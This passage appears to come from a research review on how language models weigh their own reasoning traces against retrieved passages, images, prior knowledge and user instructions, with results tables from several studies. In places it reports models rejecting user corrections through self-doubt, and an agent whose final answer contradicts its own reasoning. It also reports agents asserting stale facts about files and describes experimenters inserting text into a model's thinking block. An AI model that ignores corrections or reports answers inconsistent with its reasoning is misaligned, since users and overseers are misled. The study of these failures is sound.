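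The conflicting cells give only the difference between the trace effect and the evidence effect, not the size of either. A difference of 1.30 could come from effects of 5.3 and 4.0, or from effects of 1.4 and 0.1, in which case the document hardly matters. Once the prior is known, the matching cells give the sum of the effects, which in the third row is 3.89 + 0.90, or about 4.8. Combined with the difference of 1.30, this gives a trace effect of 3.0, an evidence effect of 1.7, and a weight on the trace of 0.64.

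Models usually answer correctly when the trace and the evidence agree, and when accuracy is near 100%, a tiny change in it makes a large change in log-odds. Two errors in 100 trials are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 93% to 99.8%. Over that range, the sum rises from 3.5 to 6.9, the evidence effect rises from 1.1 to 2.8, and the weight on the trace falls from 0.69 to 0.59. When there are no errors, as in the last row, the data put no upper limit on the sum. As the sum grows while the difference stays fixed, the calculated weight approaches one half, however consistently the model follows the trace when the two conflict.

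Real tests come close to this ceiling. In the study by Li and colleagues, two of the models answered 87.7 to 96.7% of the matching cases correctly. The questions also allowed free-text answers, so a wrong answer could be something other than the rival answer. Such errors are of little use for estimating the odds between the two, so even fewer trials are useful than the accuracy figures suggest.

A researcher with access to a model's probabilities can read the log-odds directly instead of counting rare errors. Kawada and Kellis did this for the proposed answer and the correct one. Two of their models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, accepted proposed answers so often that one comparison of acceptance rates reached its ceiling, but the probabilities still gave usable estimates for both models.

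Under Bayes' rule, a model's log-odds before it sees a proposed answer should carry over in full, with a weight of 1. Kawada and Kellis write the final log-odds as a prior weight times the earlier log-odds, plus a term for the evidence, and they measured the prior weight at 0.20 to 0.65 in nine models. The weight was lower when the proposed answer came from a tool than when a user stated it. In the most extreme case, Gemma-4-E4B kept 0.60 of its earlier log-odds after a user's statement and none after a tool's output. A researcher who measures the prior by asking the question without any documents, then subtracts it in full from the later log-odds, would therefore subtract too much. The crossed design avoids this error because it estimates the prior with a document and a trace already in the context.

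An ideal observer can also weigh sources in log-odds. With two options and independent sources, a trace that is right 90% of the time should shift the log-odds by the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.1, which is 2.2, and evidence that is right 80% of the time should shift them by 1.4. The ideal weight on the trace is then 2.2/(2.2 + 1.4), or 0.61. Another recent study, *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), expresses the weight of a belief as an equivalent number of observations.

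Simple addition still assumes that each effect is the same size whether the sources agree or conflict, and there is good reason to doubt this for traces. Kawada and Kellis note that a rational reader gives no extra weight to a message that only repeats an earlier one. If a model treated its trace as a restatement of the document, their agreement would add little confidence, and the sum in the matching cells would be too small to describe the conflicts. Researchers cannot detect this from the four cells alone, but trials with the document and no trace can help because they measure the evidence effect separately.

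### BayesBench

Two research teams have applied the numerical formulas to models that accept both images and text. Ma and colleagues tested nine models on BayesBench, a benchmark with four tasks. The models estimate the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two line lengths, the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, and the duration of a conversation from its transcript. The first three tasks come as text, as an image, or as both. For the marker and the line lengths, the text version is a drawing made of typed characters.

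The researchers measured each model's errors with text alone and with the image alone, then calculated how accurate an ideal combination of the two would be. One version of this benchmark weights each source by its inverse variance. The other first corrects each source for systematic drift and then uses the correlated-error formula, since the errors in two estimates from the same model may well be related.

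The most striking failure was GPT-5 Mini's on the path task. Its error, as a fraction of the error from always guessing the middle of the range, was about 0.01 with text alone and 0.2 with the image alone. If the errors are independent, the ideal weight on the image is about 0.0025, so the model should have almost ignored the image. When it had both sources, its answers still moved with the image and were less accurate than the best weighted average, which the formula gives. Llama-4 Maverick was more accurate than that average, which is possible because a language model can combine sources in more complicated ways. A flexible statistical model that allowed for such combinations fitted Maverick's answers better than any weighted average did.

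BayesBench also scores whether a model relies more on its prior when it should, for example after the researchers blur the image or tell the model that the data are noisy. GPT-5 Mini scores highest, with nearly 12 out of 15. The score counts only the direction of each change, so a model can shift its weights the right way every time and still have the wrong weights.

### The marker on a ruler

Xie and Alanwar varied the reliability of the text as well as the image. Six models were given a picture of a red marker on a line numbered from 0 to 1 and a sentence about the marker's position. The marker ranged from a sharp dot to a wide blur in a noisy picture. The sentence gave either an exact position or a range, such as between 0.4 and 0.6, and the widest range covered half the line. The image and text each had six levels of reliability, which made 36 combinations with 250 trials each. On most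 trials, the positions in the text and image differed by 0.05 or 0.10. The researchers fitted the models' answers to the two positions and used the image's coefficient as its weight.

They then compared these weights with those of two ideal observers, which interpret the sentence differently. The Gaussian observer treats the middle of the stated range as the most likely position and allows for positions outside it. The uniform observer takes the sentence literally, treating every position in the range as equally likely and any position outside it as impossible. The difference matters because the marker in the image was outside the stated range on 39% of the conflict trials. A slope of 1 means that a model's weights changed across the 36 combinations as much as the ideal observer's did. The last column comes from a version of the prompt that did not ask the model to combine the two sources.

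| Model | Slope, Gaussian ideal | Slope, uniform ideal | Slope, uniform ideal, no request to combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 | not run |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.29 |

Two of the models look almost ideal by the Gaussian standard but clearly fall short by the uniform one. The uniform standard seems fairer, since the sentence gives a range without suggesting that values near the middle are more likely. Phi-4-multimodal's slope more than doubled when the prompt stopped asking it to combine the sources, so these figures depend on the prompt's wording and are not fixed properties of the models.

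The slopes are harder to interpret because between 39 and 78% of the individual answers, depending on the model, were exactly the midpoint of the stated range. A model that copies the midpoint on 70% of trials and reads the image on the other 30% gets an image weight of 0.3 without averaging the two sources. Xie and Alanwar conclude that a weight of 0.3 often came from this kind of switching. A slope near 1 may therefore show only that a model copied the text less often as the text became vaguer.

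Neither study treats a reasoning trace as a cue. Ma and colleagues told their models to answer without reasoning, and the experimenters supplied the sentences in the ruler experiment. Xie and Alanwar also blurred the image and widened the range separately, so errors in the two were unlikely to be correlated. This made it reasonable to use a benchmark that assumes independent errors. That benchmark would be wrong for a trace that a model wrote after looking at the image.

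## Testing reasoning against documents in the prompt

Li and colleagues applied the crossed design to traces and documents. Their questions came from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two sets of factual questions that a reader can answer only by combining several paragraphs. For example, one paragraph might name the host of a show, and another might name the town where that host was born. Each question also comes with distractor paragraphs, which don't help answer it.

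### Making two versions of the evidence

From the first 2,000 validation questions in each set, the researchers selected those that required two linked facts and had a short answer that appeared in the supporting paragraphs but not in the distractors. For each question, they used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to generate a different real entity of the same type, such as another city if the answer was a city. They replaced the true answer with this substitute throughout the supporting paragraphs and discarded edits that still mentioned the original. This left 942 pairs of passages from HotpotQA and 674 from MuSiQue.

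An edited passage may contradict itself or support no clear answer. If a model didn't follow such a passage, it would seem to rely on its trace more than it did. The researchers therefore had Gemma 3 27B answer each question separately from the original and edited passages, using only those passages even if they contradicted its prior knowledge. They kept a pair only if Gemma gave the original answer for the original passages and the substitute for the edited ones. This left 683 HotpotQA pairs and 417 MuSiQue pairs.

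Each tested model then wrote one trace from the original passages and one from the edited passages. The researchers kept a pair only if each trace stated the answer from the passages it was based on and not the answer from the other version. This left 382 to 642 HotpotQA pairs and 281 to 364 MuSiQue pairs, depending on the model.

Every model answered each remaining question in all four combinations of passages and traces. In the two combinations where the passages and trace conflicted, the researchers scored each answer as evidence-following or trace-following, or as "other" if it matched both rival answers or neither. They averaged the rates over these two combinations.

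### Continuation and the separate answer call

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Google's Gemma4-E4B and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B each answered the same conflicts in two ways, by continuation and in a separate answer call. For continuation, the researchers rebuilt the original reasoning prompt with the current passages, inserted the stored trace into the model's thinking block, closed the block and let the model write its answer. For the separate answer call, they turned thinking off and sent a new request that asked for a short answer and gave the question, the trace and the passages, in that order.

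In continuation, the trace is in the thinking block after the passages, and the prompt still contains the instruction to reason. In the separate call, the trace is part of the user's message, the passages come last, and the model is instructed only to answer. The model can't reason any further in either configuration.

The table below gives results when the models saw only the supporting paragraphs. Trace contributions are in percentage points and come from cases where the trace and passages agreed.

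| Model and questions | Evidence-following, continuation | Evidence-following, separate call | Trace contribution, continuation | Trace contribution, separate call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 78.0% | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Gemma4-E4B, HotpotQA | 13.6% | 74.2% | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | 14.1% | 60.1% | 6.6 | 3.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, MuSiQue | 11.8% | 62.1% | 13.7 | 11.1 |
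| Gemma4-E4B, MuSiQue | 9.5% | 59.5% | 14.4 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, MuSiQue | 10.7% | 40.7% | 14.1 | 9.6 |

The separate call raised evidence-following by 29.9 to 60.6 points. For gpt-oss-20b on HotpotQA, trace-following fell from 69.4% to 15.9%. When the trace and passages agreed, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma4-E4B were at most 1.9 points less accurate in the separate call than in continuation, and Qwen3-14B was more accurate, so the models were not disregarding traces in general.

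### Why deleting a trace does not show which source wins

The trace contributions of the two configurations differ by at most 4.7 points. A researcher who only deleted traces would therefore have concluded that the models used their traces about equally in both.

Under continuation, gpt-oss-20b answered 92.0% of HotpotQA questions correctly from the passages without a trace, and 96.7% with a trace that agreed. These figures suggest that the passages accounted for most of the model's accuracy, yet it usually followed the trace when the two conflicted. Deletion compares accuracy with both the passages and the trace to accuracy with the passages alone. When the passages are nearly enough on their own, a trace can add only a few points, even if it is strong enough to override them.

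Deletion tests can also overstate the trace's influence. Li and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, using separate calls on HotpotQA. Removing the trace changed 23.9% of its answers, while removing all the evidence changed only 6.9%, so the trace seems to have more influence. But when the trace and passages conflicted, with the distractors included, the model followed the passages in 53.4% of cases and the trace in 38.9%. Removing the evidence left most answers unchanged because the trace still contained the conclusion.

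It is less clear that following the trace was a mistake, since nobody told the models that the passages had changed. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-14B under continuation was right 80.6% of the time without its trace and 87.1% with it, so in ordinary use the trace is probably right more often than the model's quick reading of the passages when the two disagree. But a model can benefit from its trace without deferring to it. In the separate call, the models gained about as much accuracy from the trace but followed it far less often when it conflicted with the passages.

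### The direction of the edit

A model may already have learned the original answer. That prior knowledge would support the passages when they are unedited and the trace when they are edited. Consistent with this, every model followed the trace more often with edited passages, in every configuration. In the separate call on HotpotQA, gpt-oss-20b followed the trace 22.5% of the time when it gave the original answer and 9.4% of the time when it gave the substitute.

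The log-odds formula separates this prior from the effects of the two sources. For gpt-oss-20b on HotpotQA, the two conflicting combinations give a prior toward the original answer of 0.44 under continuation and 0.52 in the separate call. The trace effect minus the evidence effect is 1.11 under continuation and −1.68 in the separate call. The prior therefore barely changed between configurations, but the trace was the stronger source under continuation and the evidence was stronger in the separate call. These values are rough because they pool hundreds of questions. Some edited passages may also still hint at the original answer, which this calculation would count as part of the prior.

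The difference between the two directions was largest for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Given only the supporting paragraphs, it followed the trace in 16.1% of cases when the trace stated the substitute and in 54.4% when the trace stated the original answer. A larger model probably already knows more of these answers, so averaging the two directions hides more of the difference.

### Input order, model size and distractors

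Li and colleagues tested why the two configurations differ by changing only the order of the inputs in the separate call, putting the trace after the passages, as in continuation. On HotpotQA, evidence-following fell from 74.2% to 37.8% for Gemma4-E4B and from 60.1% to 28.8% for Qwen3-14B. Across both question sets, this change accounted for 60 to 91% of the difference between the configurations for these two models, so models seem to favor whatever they read last.

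The order mattered less for gpt-oss-20b, whose evidence-following fell only from 78.0% to 70.8% on HotpotQA. Most of its difference must come from the thinking block or the instruction, but the researchers changed these together, so their separate effects are unknown. Labeling the trace as the model's own earlier reasoning did not make any of the three models rely on it more.

Larger models followed the evidence somewhat more often. The researchers compared four sizes of Qwen3 under continuation, using only the pairs that all four had retained. The rate rose from 8.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model to 21.4% for the 32-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, and from 4.3% to 18.6% on MuSiQue. For Qwen3-14B, switching to a separate call had at least twice as large an effect.

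Adding the distractor paragraphs weakened the advantage of the separate call. Evidence-following fell from 60.1% to 45.5% for Qwen3-14B on HotpotQA. It fell from 62.1% to 41.3% for gpt-oss-20b on MuSiQue, so that model now followed the stale trace more often than the current passages. Gemma4-E4B's rate hardly changed on HotpotQA and fell about 7 points on MuSiQue.

Some of this shift is reasonable, because the distractors made the passages a less reliable cue for gpt-oss-20b. Without a trace, the model answered 58.9% of the MuSiQue questions correctly when distractors were present, compared with 83.4% when it saw only the supporting paragraphs. An ideal observer would also have moved some weight to the trace.

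### Ways to correct a stale trace

Li and colleagues tried two further remedies on Qwen3-14B. One kept the continuation setup but added an instruction to check each step of the reasoning against the evidence, and to answer from the evidence if the two conflicted. The other started a new round of reasoning over the current passages and presented the old trace as notes that might be outdated or wrong.

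| Method | Trace-following, HotpotQA | Evidence-following, HotpotQA | Trace-following, MuSiQue | Evidence-following, MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 72.2% | 14.1% | 79.8% | 10.7% |
| Continuation with instruction to verify | 73.6% | 12.9% | 80.4% | 9.8% |
| Separate answer call | 34.0% | 60.1% | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| Fresh reasoning | 4.4% | 86.6% | 10.9% | 80.8% |

The instruction to verify did not help, likely because the model can only check its work by writing out the check and had no space to do so. The instruction was near the start of the prompt, and by the time the model could write anything, the thinking block had closed and the answer came next.

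Fresh reasoning worked almost as well as having no stale trace at all. With the old notes in view, the model reached the right answer for 86.6% of the HotpotQA passages, compared with 90.2% for its original reasoning. Reasoning afresh generated about twice as much text, 145 tokens per answer instead of 77. The warning that the notes might be outdated may have helped, but it can't explain the whole improvement, because the instruction to verify included a similar warning.

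The same ranking held for mistakes that the researchers had not planted. They had gpt-oss-20b write traces from the distractors alone, which usually led to wrong answers, and then supplied the supporting paragraphs. Among the HotpotQA questions that the model had failed in both configurations, adding these paragraphs next to the old trace corrected 4.1% under continuation and 32.4% in a separate call. Writing a new trace from the supporting paragraphs corrected about 50% in both configurations. A system that retrieves better documents after reasoning should therefore reason again if possible.

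These results come from short factual questions in English and mostly from small open models. The traces were also short. Qwen3-14B's averaged 68 tokens on HotpotQA, and 90% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's were a single line. Modern models often write thousands of tokens on harder problems, which gives them more chances to detect a discrepancy but also more text in which to repeat an earlier conclusion.

The filter on traces also matters because it kept only pairs whose traces stated the answer outright, and a stated answer is easy to copy. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the filter removed 51 of 200 pairs, 48 of them only because the trace from the edited passages also named the original answer. Some of these traces may have named it because the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training. If so, the test left out the cases in which the model showed the most doubt about the passage.

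### Corrections that arrive during long reasoning

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, studied much longer traces on mathematics and programming problems. They interrupted models partway through their reasoning with a correction to the problem. To create each test, GPT-5 altered a standard benchmark problem and wrote an update that restored the original. The researchers checked every example by hand. In one example, the altered problem described a triangle with two sides of 10 units, and the update changed those sides to 8.

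The researchers cut the trace at points between 10% and 90% of its length, inserted the update between tags, and let the model continue reasoning. A message at the start had told the model to expect updates in this format and to use them. Accuracy still fell, by up to 60% when the update came late. The researchers also checked whether models were recalling benchmark answers from training. When models received the altered problems without any update, they almost never gave the original answers, so they were evidently solving the problems as given.

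Models often read the update and then reasoned their way to rejecting it. In one problem about a band competition, scores could originally range from 0 to some maximum, and the update changed the minimum to 1. The model repeated the correction but then pointed out that the minimum had originally been 0. Wu and colleagues call this self-doubt. Using GPT-5 to classify the failures, they attributed roughly 80% of the errors to self-doubt when the update came 30% of the way through the trace. Their own labels agreed with GPT-5's on 88% of a sample of 50. The rate of self-doubt varied between models, and gpt-oss-20b rarely showed it.

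The old problem statement stayed in the prompt, so the update conflicted with both the trace and the original question. In the experiments on edited passages, by contrast, the outdated passage was removed and only the trace still contained the old answer. Wu and colleagues also scored only whether the final answer was correct. A wrong answer could be the solution to the old problem or the result of a mistake in redoing the work, so the loss of accuracy doesn't measure how often models followed the trace.

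The researchers then added a short statement after the update, written in the model's own voice, saying that the update really came from the user and that the reasoning had to change. This fully restored accuracy on the easier mathematics problems in GSM8K and MATH-500, but only partly restored it on competition mathematics and programming. Putting the update in a new user message helped slightly less. Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters generally responded to updates with the added statement, while one with 1.7 billion struggled even with simple problems.

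With the added text, models usually needed fewer tokens to finish after an update than to restart from scratch. On programming problems, gpt-oss-20b kept about the same accuracy wherever the update came, and its total reasoning never exceeded 110% of the uninterrupted length. Restarting was an easy choice for the factual questions because a new trace took only about 70 tokens.

*LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) reports that newer Qwen models also responded to corrections and changed images that arrived while they were reasoning. The models ran in a system designed to handle such changes.

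### Images swapped after the model has reasoned

Models that reason about pictures sometimes write that they will look at the picture again. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they actually do so. The researchers assembled 800 pairs of similar images, mostly diagrams and charts, in which a small difference changes the answer to a question. The model reasoned about the first image and reached an answer. The researchers then replaced the first image with the second, added a sentence in the model's voice about checking the figure again, and let the model continue.

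In one example, a model had listed the lengths of the bars in a chart and concluded that the bar labeled "Burlywood" was not the shortest. In the replacement chart, Burlywood was the shortest, but the model repeated the old lengths and answer. The model had full access to the new image, because the software processed the entire prompt again after the swap. Five volunteers who compared 50 pairs each found the relevant difference every time.

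The researchers also ended the model's response after its first answer, then asked it in a new user message to check the image again. The table compares accuracy in these two setups with accuracy when models saw only the replacement image. Unlike "Instruct" versions, "Thinking" versions are specially trained to reason at length.

| Model | Replacement image alone | Model continues its own response | New user message |
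|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 67.5% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 75.8% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 82.8% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 84.4% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

The largest model lost about 50 percentage points of accuracy when it continued its own response, and regained all of them after a user message. Shi and colleagues report a slightly larger loss, 54.6 points, because they measure it from the model's 88.8% accuracy on the first image in each pair. The drop was much larger for the Thinking versions than for the Instruct versions, and the biggest models did no better than small ones. Accuracy declined steadily as the researchers kept more of the original trace.

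These errors seem to come from following the earlier reasoning. The 235-billion-parameter Thinking model answered 125 questions incorrectly before the swap and was still wrong on 80 of them afterward. In 72 of those 80 cases, it repeated its earlier error despite the new picture. When the researchers substituted a completely unrelated image, this model detected the change in 35.6% of cases while continuing its response, compared with 98.3% after a user message.

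The recovery seems to require both a new user turn and a meaningful request within it. The largest Thinking model scored 85.4% with an actual user request, but only 37.9% when the user turn contained nothing between its opening and closing markers, and 47.8% when a warning about an image mismatch appeared inside the model's own response.

Input order can't explain this recovery, since the image came before the trace in both setups. By contrast, in the separate call on text, moving the passages to the end produced much of the gain for two of the three models. Li and colleagues point out that the image study also differed in letting models reason further in both setups. The user message may therefore have worked by prompting a genuine second round of reasoning, which was also the most effective remedy for stale text traces.

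The image study also offers some evidence about the mechanism. A transformer uses attention to draw on earlier tokens when it produces the next one. In a middle layer of the largest Thinking model, attention to the image rose about twice as much after a user request as after the model's own statement that it would look again. The researchers then doubled the attention weights on the image in the 8-billion-parameter Thinking model as it continued its response. Accuracy rose from 36.6% to 54.8%, so weak attention to the image causes part of the failure, but evidently not all of it.

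Researchers have not been able to properly test closed commercial models for this failure or the one Wu and colleagues found, because the providers do not let outsiders insert text into a model's reasoning. Shi and colleagues could test Google's Gemini 3 Flash only with the new user message, and it scored 86.1%, close to its normal 88.5%. Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.4-Mini write its reasoning in its visible answer and saw self-doubt there too, but the model performs much worse this way than with its native reasoning.

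### Outdated conclusions in agents

Agents, models that use tools over many steps, encounter such conflicts without an experimenter creating them. An agent may read a file that a colleague later edits, while the old contents remain in the agent's context. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, describe agents that make false claims about the current files for this reason. Their system, Concord, links each observation to its source and updates, annotates or hides the observation when the source changes. This removes the conflict before the model has to resolve it.

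An agent can also pass an outdated conclusion on to another agent. In *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026), small models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters had to choose an action after receiving notes that included outdated conclusions. Of their wrong choices, 94 to 100% matched the outdated value. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, including 32 copies of an outdated conclusion reduced accuracy by 15 points compared with leaving it out. Neutral notes of the same length did not reduce accuracy, so the errors came from the content of the notes rather than the added length.

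*LiveGeo* (2026), a benchmark for agents that plan with geographic data, includes a case in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 updated its reasoning but not its answer. The model had to decide whether a trip would fit within 56 minutes. It first estimated 50 minutes and answered yes. A traffic notice then lengthened the first leg from 18 to 30 minutes, bringing the total to 62. Claude included the new durations in its submission and wrote that the trip could not finish in time, but left the yes-or-no field set to yes. A test that checks only for answers copied from an old trace would miss this error, because the final answer contradicted the model's latest reasoning, which was correct.

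## Testing reasoning against prior knowledge and the user's request

Researchers can estimate a model's prior after the test in Li and colleagues' crossed design, because it includes two versions of each document. When the only evidence against the trace is the model's prior, there is no second document to swap, so the prior has to be measured first, with the same model and questions.

### Measuring the prior

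The most direct method is to ask each question with no documents and with reasoning turned off. Reasoning has to be off because a reasoning trace in the model's context may change its answer.

A single correct answer may be a lucky guess. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) describes a procedure that uses three phrasings of each question. For each phrasing, the model gives its most probable answer, then several randomly sampled ones. The phrasing counts as matched if the first answer and enough of the samples are correct, as missed if the first answer is wrong and few samples are correct, and as uncertain otherwise. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) also requires the model to reject the rival answer, because a model asked whether a statement is true tends to agree with whatever the user asserts.

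These filters pick out questions whose answers a model knows, but they don't show how strongly it leans toward those answers. Repeated sampling gives a rough measure. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, count how many of six runs produce a given fact, assuming that a model states what it knows every time and what it guesses only sometimes. Six runs is a small sample, so a fact that the model states 60% of the time will still appear in all six about one time in 20. When answers are in free text, researchers also have to group samples that mean the same thing. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) measures unstable knowledge with semantic entropy, which is low when nearly all the samples share one meaning and rises as they spread over more meanings.

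If the software reports probabilities, a researcher can use them to read how strongly a model leans toward an answer and convert that to log-odds. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, averaged the log-probabilities of the tokens in each answer a model gave without documents. On questions whose answer was a name, GPT-4o's answers had an average probability of 0.85 but only 44.5% were correct, so a strong prior is not always reliable.

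An answer's probability also depends on the prompt. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) compared two answers that the same model had given to a question under different prompts. In a bare prompt, the two had about the same probability. In the prompt that had produced one of them, that answer's probability was about 0.19 higher than the other's. Even irrelevant text can weaken a prior. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites an earlier study in which six models stopped giving answers that matched their prior knowledge in over 60% of cases after reading an unrelated passage. The safest baseline is therefore a prompt as close as possible to the real test, with unrelated text of similar length in place of the reasoning trace.

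### How an unmeasured prior misleads

The effect of a reasoning trace should be measured against how often the model would have given the same answer without it. Suppose a researcher inserts a trace that argues for one of two answers, and the model gives that answer on 70% of trials. If it would have given that answer on 65% of trials without the trace, the trace raised the log-odds by only 0.23. On a second question, the model gives the trace's answer on just 30% of trials. If it would have given that answer on 1% of trials without the trace, the trace raised the log-odds by about 3.7, 16 times as much as on the first question.

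Unmeasured prior knowledge may explain a puzzling result in Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. They inserted an arithmetic error into models' reasoning on GSM8K problems and let the models continue. In 55 to 78% of cases, three small versions of DeepSeek-R1 carried the error through to a wrong conclusion in the trace, then gave the correct final answer. But when the same models' traces went wrong without an inserted error, the final answer was correct only about 7 to 11% of the time.

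Phan and colleagues conclude that inserted errors trigger a hidden ability to notice mistakes. A simpler explanation is that the models' prior knowledge is more often right on problems with inserted errors than on problems where the models make their own. These models solve most GSM8K problems, so an inserted error usually conflicts with an answer they could have reached anyway. Traces that go wrong on their own tend to come from problems the model can't solve, where its prior knowledge is probably wrong too. Prior knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the models still recovered from some errors when the researchers hid the question and left only the corrupted trace. Measuring accuracy on each problem with reasoning turned off would show how much of the difference prior knowledge explains.

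The same uncertainty applies when a model rejects a correct reasoning trace. *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (2025) describes a problem on which a model almost always gave a wrong answer, even after the researchers inserted a complete, correct solution into its reasoning. The model may have given the solution little weight, or it may have given it a lot of weight but leaned even more strongly toward another answer.

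Li and colleagues could rule out the models' prior knowledge as the reason separate answer calls followed the evidence more often than continuation did. For gpt-oss-20b and Gemma4-E4B, the gain was 45.1 to 59.0 points even when the current evidence was the edited version, which prior knowledge would have made the models less likely to follow.

### Documents against stored knowledge

Researchers tested how models weigh documents against stored knowledge before they ran similar tests with reasoning traces. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the correct answer in a passage with another name, and models ignored the passage about 47% of the time. In a 2024 study by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, models saw fluent false passages and followed them about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata suggests, without testing it directly, that models resisted the first kind of passage because its other details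 still fitted the original answer. ClashEval found that when a model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. Across question types, each 10-point rise in the probability of the model's own answer lowered the rate of following the document by 1 to 4.5 points. Newer work confirms that models abandon weak priors more easily, but it also shows that the form of the conversation and the user's instructions can change the result completely.

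In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, five models answered 450 questions about people and creative works after reading a single false sentence. GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 98.4% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.1% of the time, however well known the fact was. In a second test, the models answered each question before seeing the false sentence in the next turn. GPT-5.5's rate fell to 84.0%, and was lower for famous subjects (71.0%) than for obscure ones (94.6%). Part of the fall may have come from the wording of the second message, which also said that a new source disagreed. Reminding GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer in a single message made almost no difference.

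In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) started with 150 multiple-choice questions on psychology, economics and health. They kept the 86 that allowed a plausible conflict and that all five of their models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, answered correctly at least 80% of the time. After reading a false encyclopedia-style article, the models usually gave the article's answer. Only about a third of responses in their multiple-choice tests, which also used two older question sets, mentioned a conflict. Those responses were much more likely to keep the correct answer.

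Models seem to give their stored knowledge more weight once it is written down. Pham Van and Tran asked the same questions with correct and incorrect facts in the context. Of the questions that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B could answer on its own, it got only 8.2% right when the context supported a wrong answer. Their system has the model write what it knows as short notes, then estimates how far to trust each note before choosing an answer. With it, the model got 67.0% of the same questions right. The notes are somewhat like a reasoning trace, since they put the model's prior knowledge into the context alongside the document. The confidence estimates and the selection step also contributed, so the improvement doesn't measure the effect of writing alone.

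They also tested a method that gives the context more weight the more it changes the model's predictions. When the context was wrong, the average weight for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.375 if the model's own answer was right and 0.367 if it wasn't. The size of a disagreement between two sources doesn't show which one to trust.

### What the user asks for

The user's instructions can also tell the model which source to use. Jeripity Venkata asked the five models 100 questions, each accompanied by a false sentence, under two instructions. When the user told them to answer only from the document, essentially every answer repeated the false claim. When the user told them to rely on their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, the rate fell to 6.1% for GPT-5.5 and 7.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Llama 4 Maverick still followed the document 50.6% of the time and DeepSeek V3 70.8%.

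Telling a model to use its own knowledge doesn't always work well. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with this instruction when the passage agreed with its knowledge, but 33.7% when a plausible passage contradicted it and 71.8% when the passage was implausible. The plausible passages came from real sources and supported answers that people actually defend. Jeripity Venkata had picked false answers at random, and some were absurd, such as an ancient Assyrian king as the father of US senator Rand Paul. Sun and colleagues also found that asking for a written rationale made models rely more on the passage, which helped when the task was about the passage and hurt when it was about the model's own knowledge.

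The weight measured for a trace is therefore specific to the instruction the user gave. A trace may seem weak because the user told the model to answer from the passages, but the model might follow the same trace if the user simply asked the question.

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) examines both the reasoning trace and the answer when two instructions conflict and one should take priority. If the model resolves the conflict correctly in its trace but its answer still violates the higher-priority instruction, the model has departed from its trace. If it misses the conflict or favors the wrong instruction in the trace, it may have reached the same bad answer by following the trace closely. A test that scores only the final answer can't distinguish these two cases.

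### Reasoning inserted against a default answer

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested inserted reasoning against a strong default in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They wrote 50 questions that each ask for a list of five, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. The questions have no single correct answer, but they sampled many lists and kept only questions for which one item appeared nearly every time. For the scientists, this default item was Albert Einstein.

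They then began the model's thinking block with a short passage in the model's voice, saying it would leave out the default item and why. Plausible reasons were mild criticisms of the item, such as health concerns about a soft drink. Extreme reasons expressed hatred of humans. The model continued reasoning from there and wrote its list. Three models answered each question 100 times with ordinary reasoning and 100 times with each kind of reason, for a total of 45,000 answers. The table shows how often the default item appeared.

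| Model | Ordinary reasoning | Extreme reason | Fall in points | Plausible reason | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 73.3 | 43.6% | 56.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 91.7 | 7.1% | 92.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 91.8 | 13.9% | 85.7 |

The question stayed the same, and the models almost never omitted the default item by chance, so the inserted text clearly caused the change. The exact sizes are less certain because two figures conflict. An appendix gives a median fall of 58.3 points for Qwen3-8B with plausible reasons, but if the inclusion rate had fallen by no more than that on half the questions, its average could not have been as low as 13.9%.

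DeepSeek-R1 resisted plausible reasons more than extreme ones, which is odd because a sensible reader would do the opposite. But the extreme versions were also phrased more forcefully. They used stronger words and capital letters and repeated the prohibition at the end, while the plausible versions stated it once, in mild terms. DeepSeek-R1 may have responded to the force of the command and paid little attention to the reason. A mild criticism may also be easier to argue with, and the model could do so because it continued reasoning after the inserted text. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to pair each kind of reason with both a mild and a forceful command.

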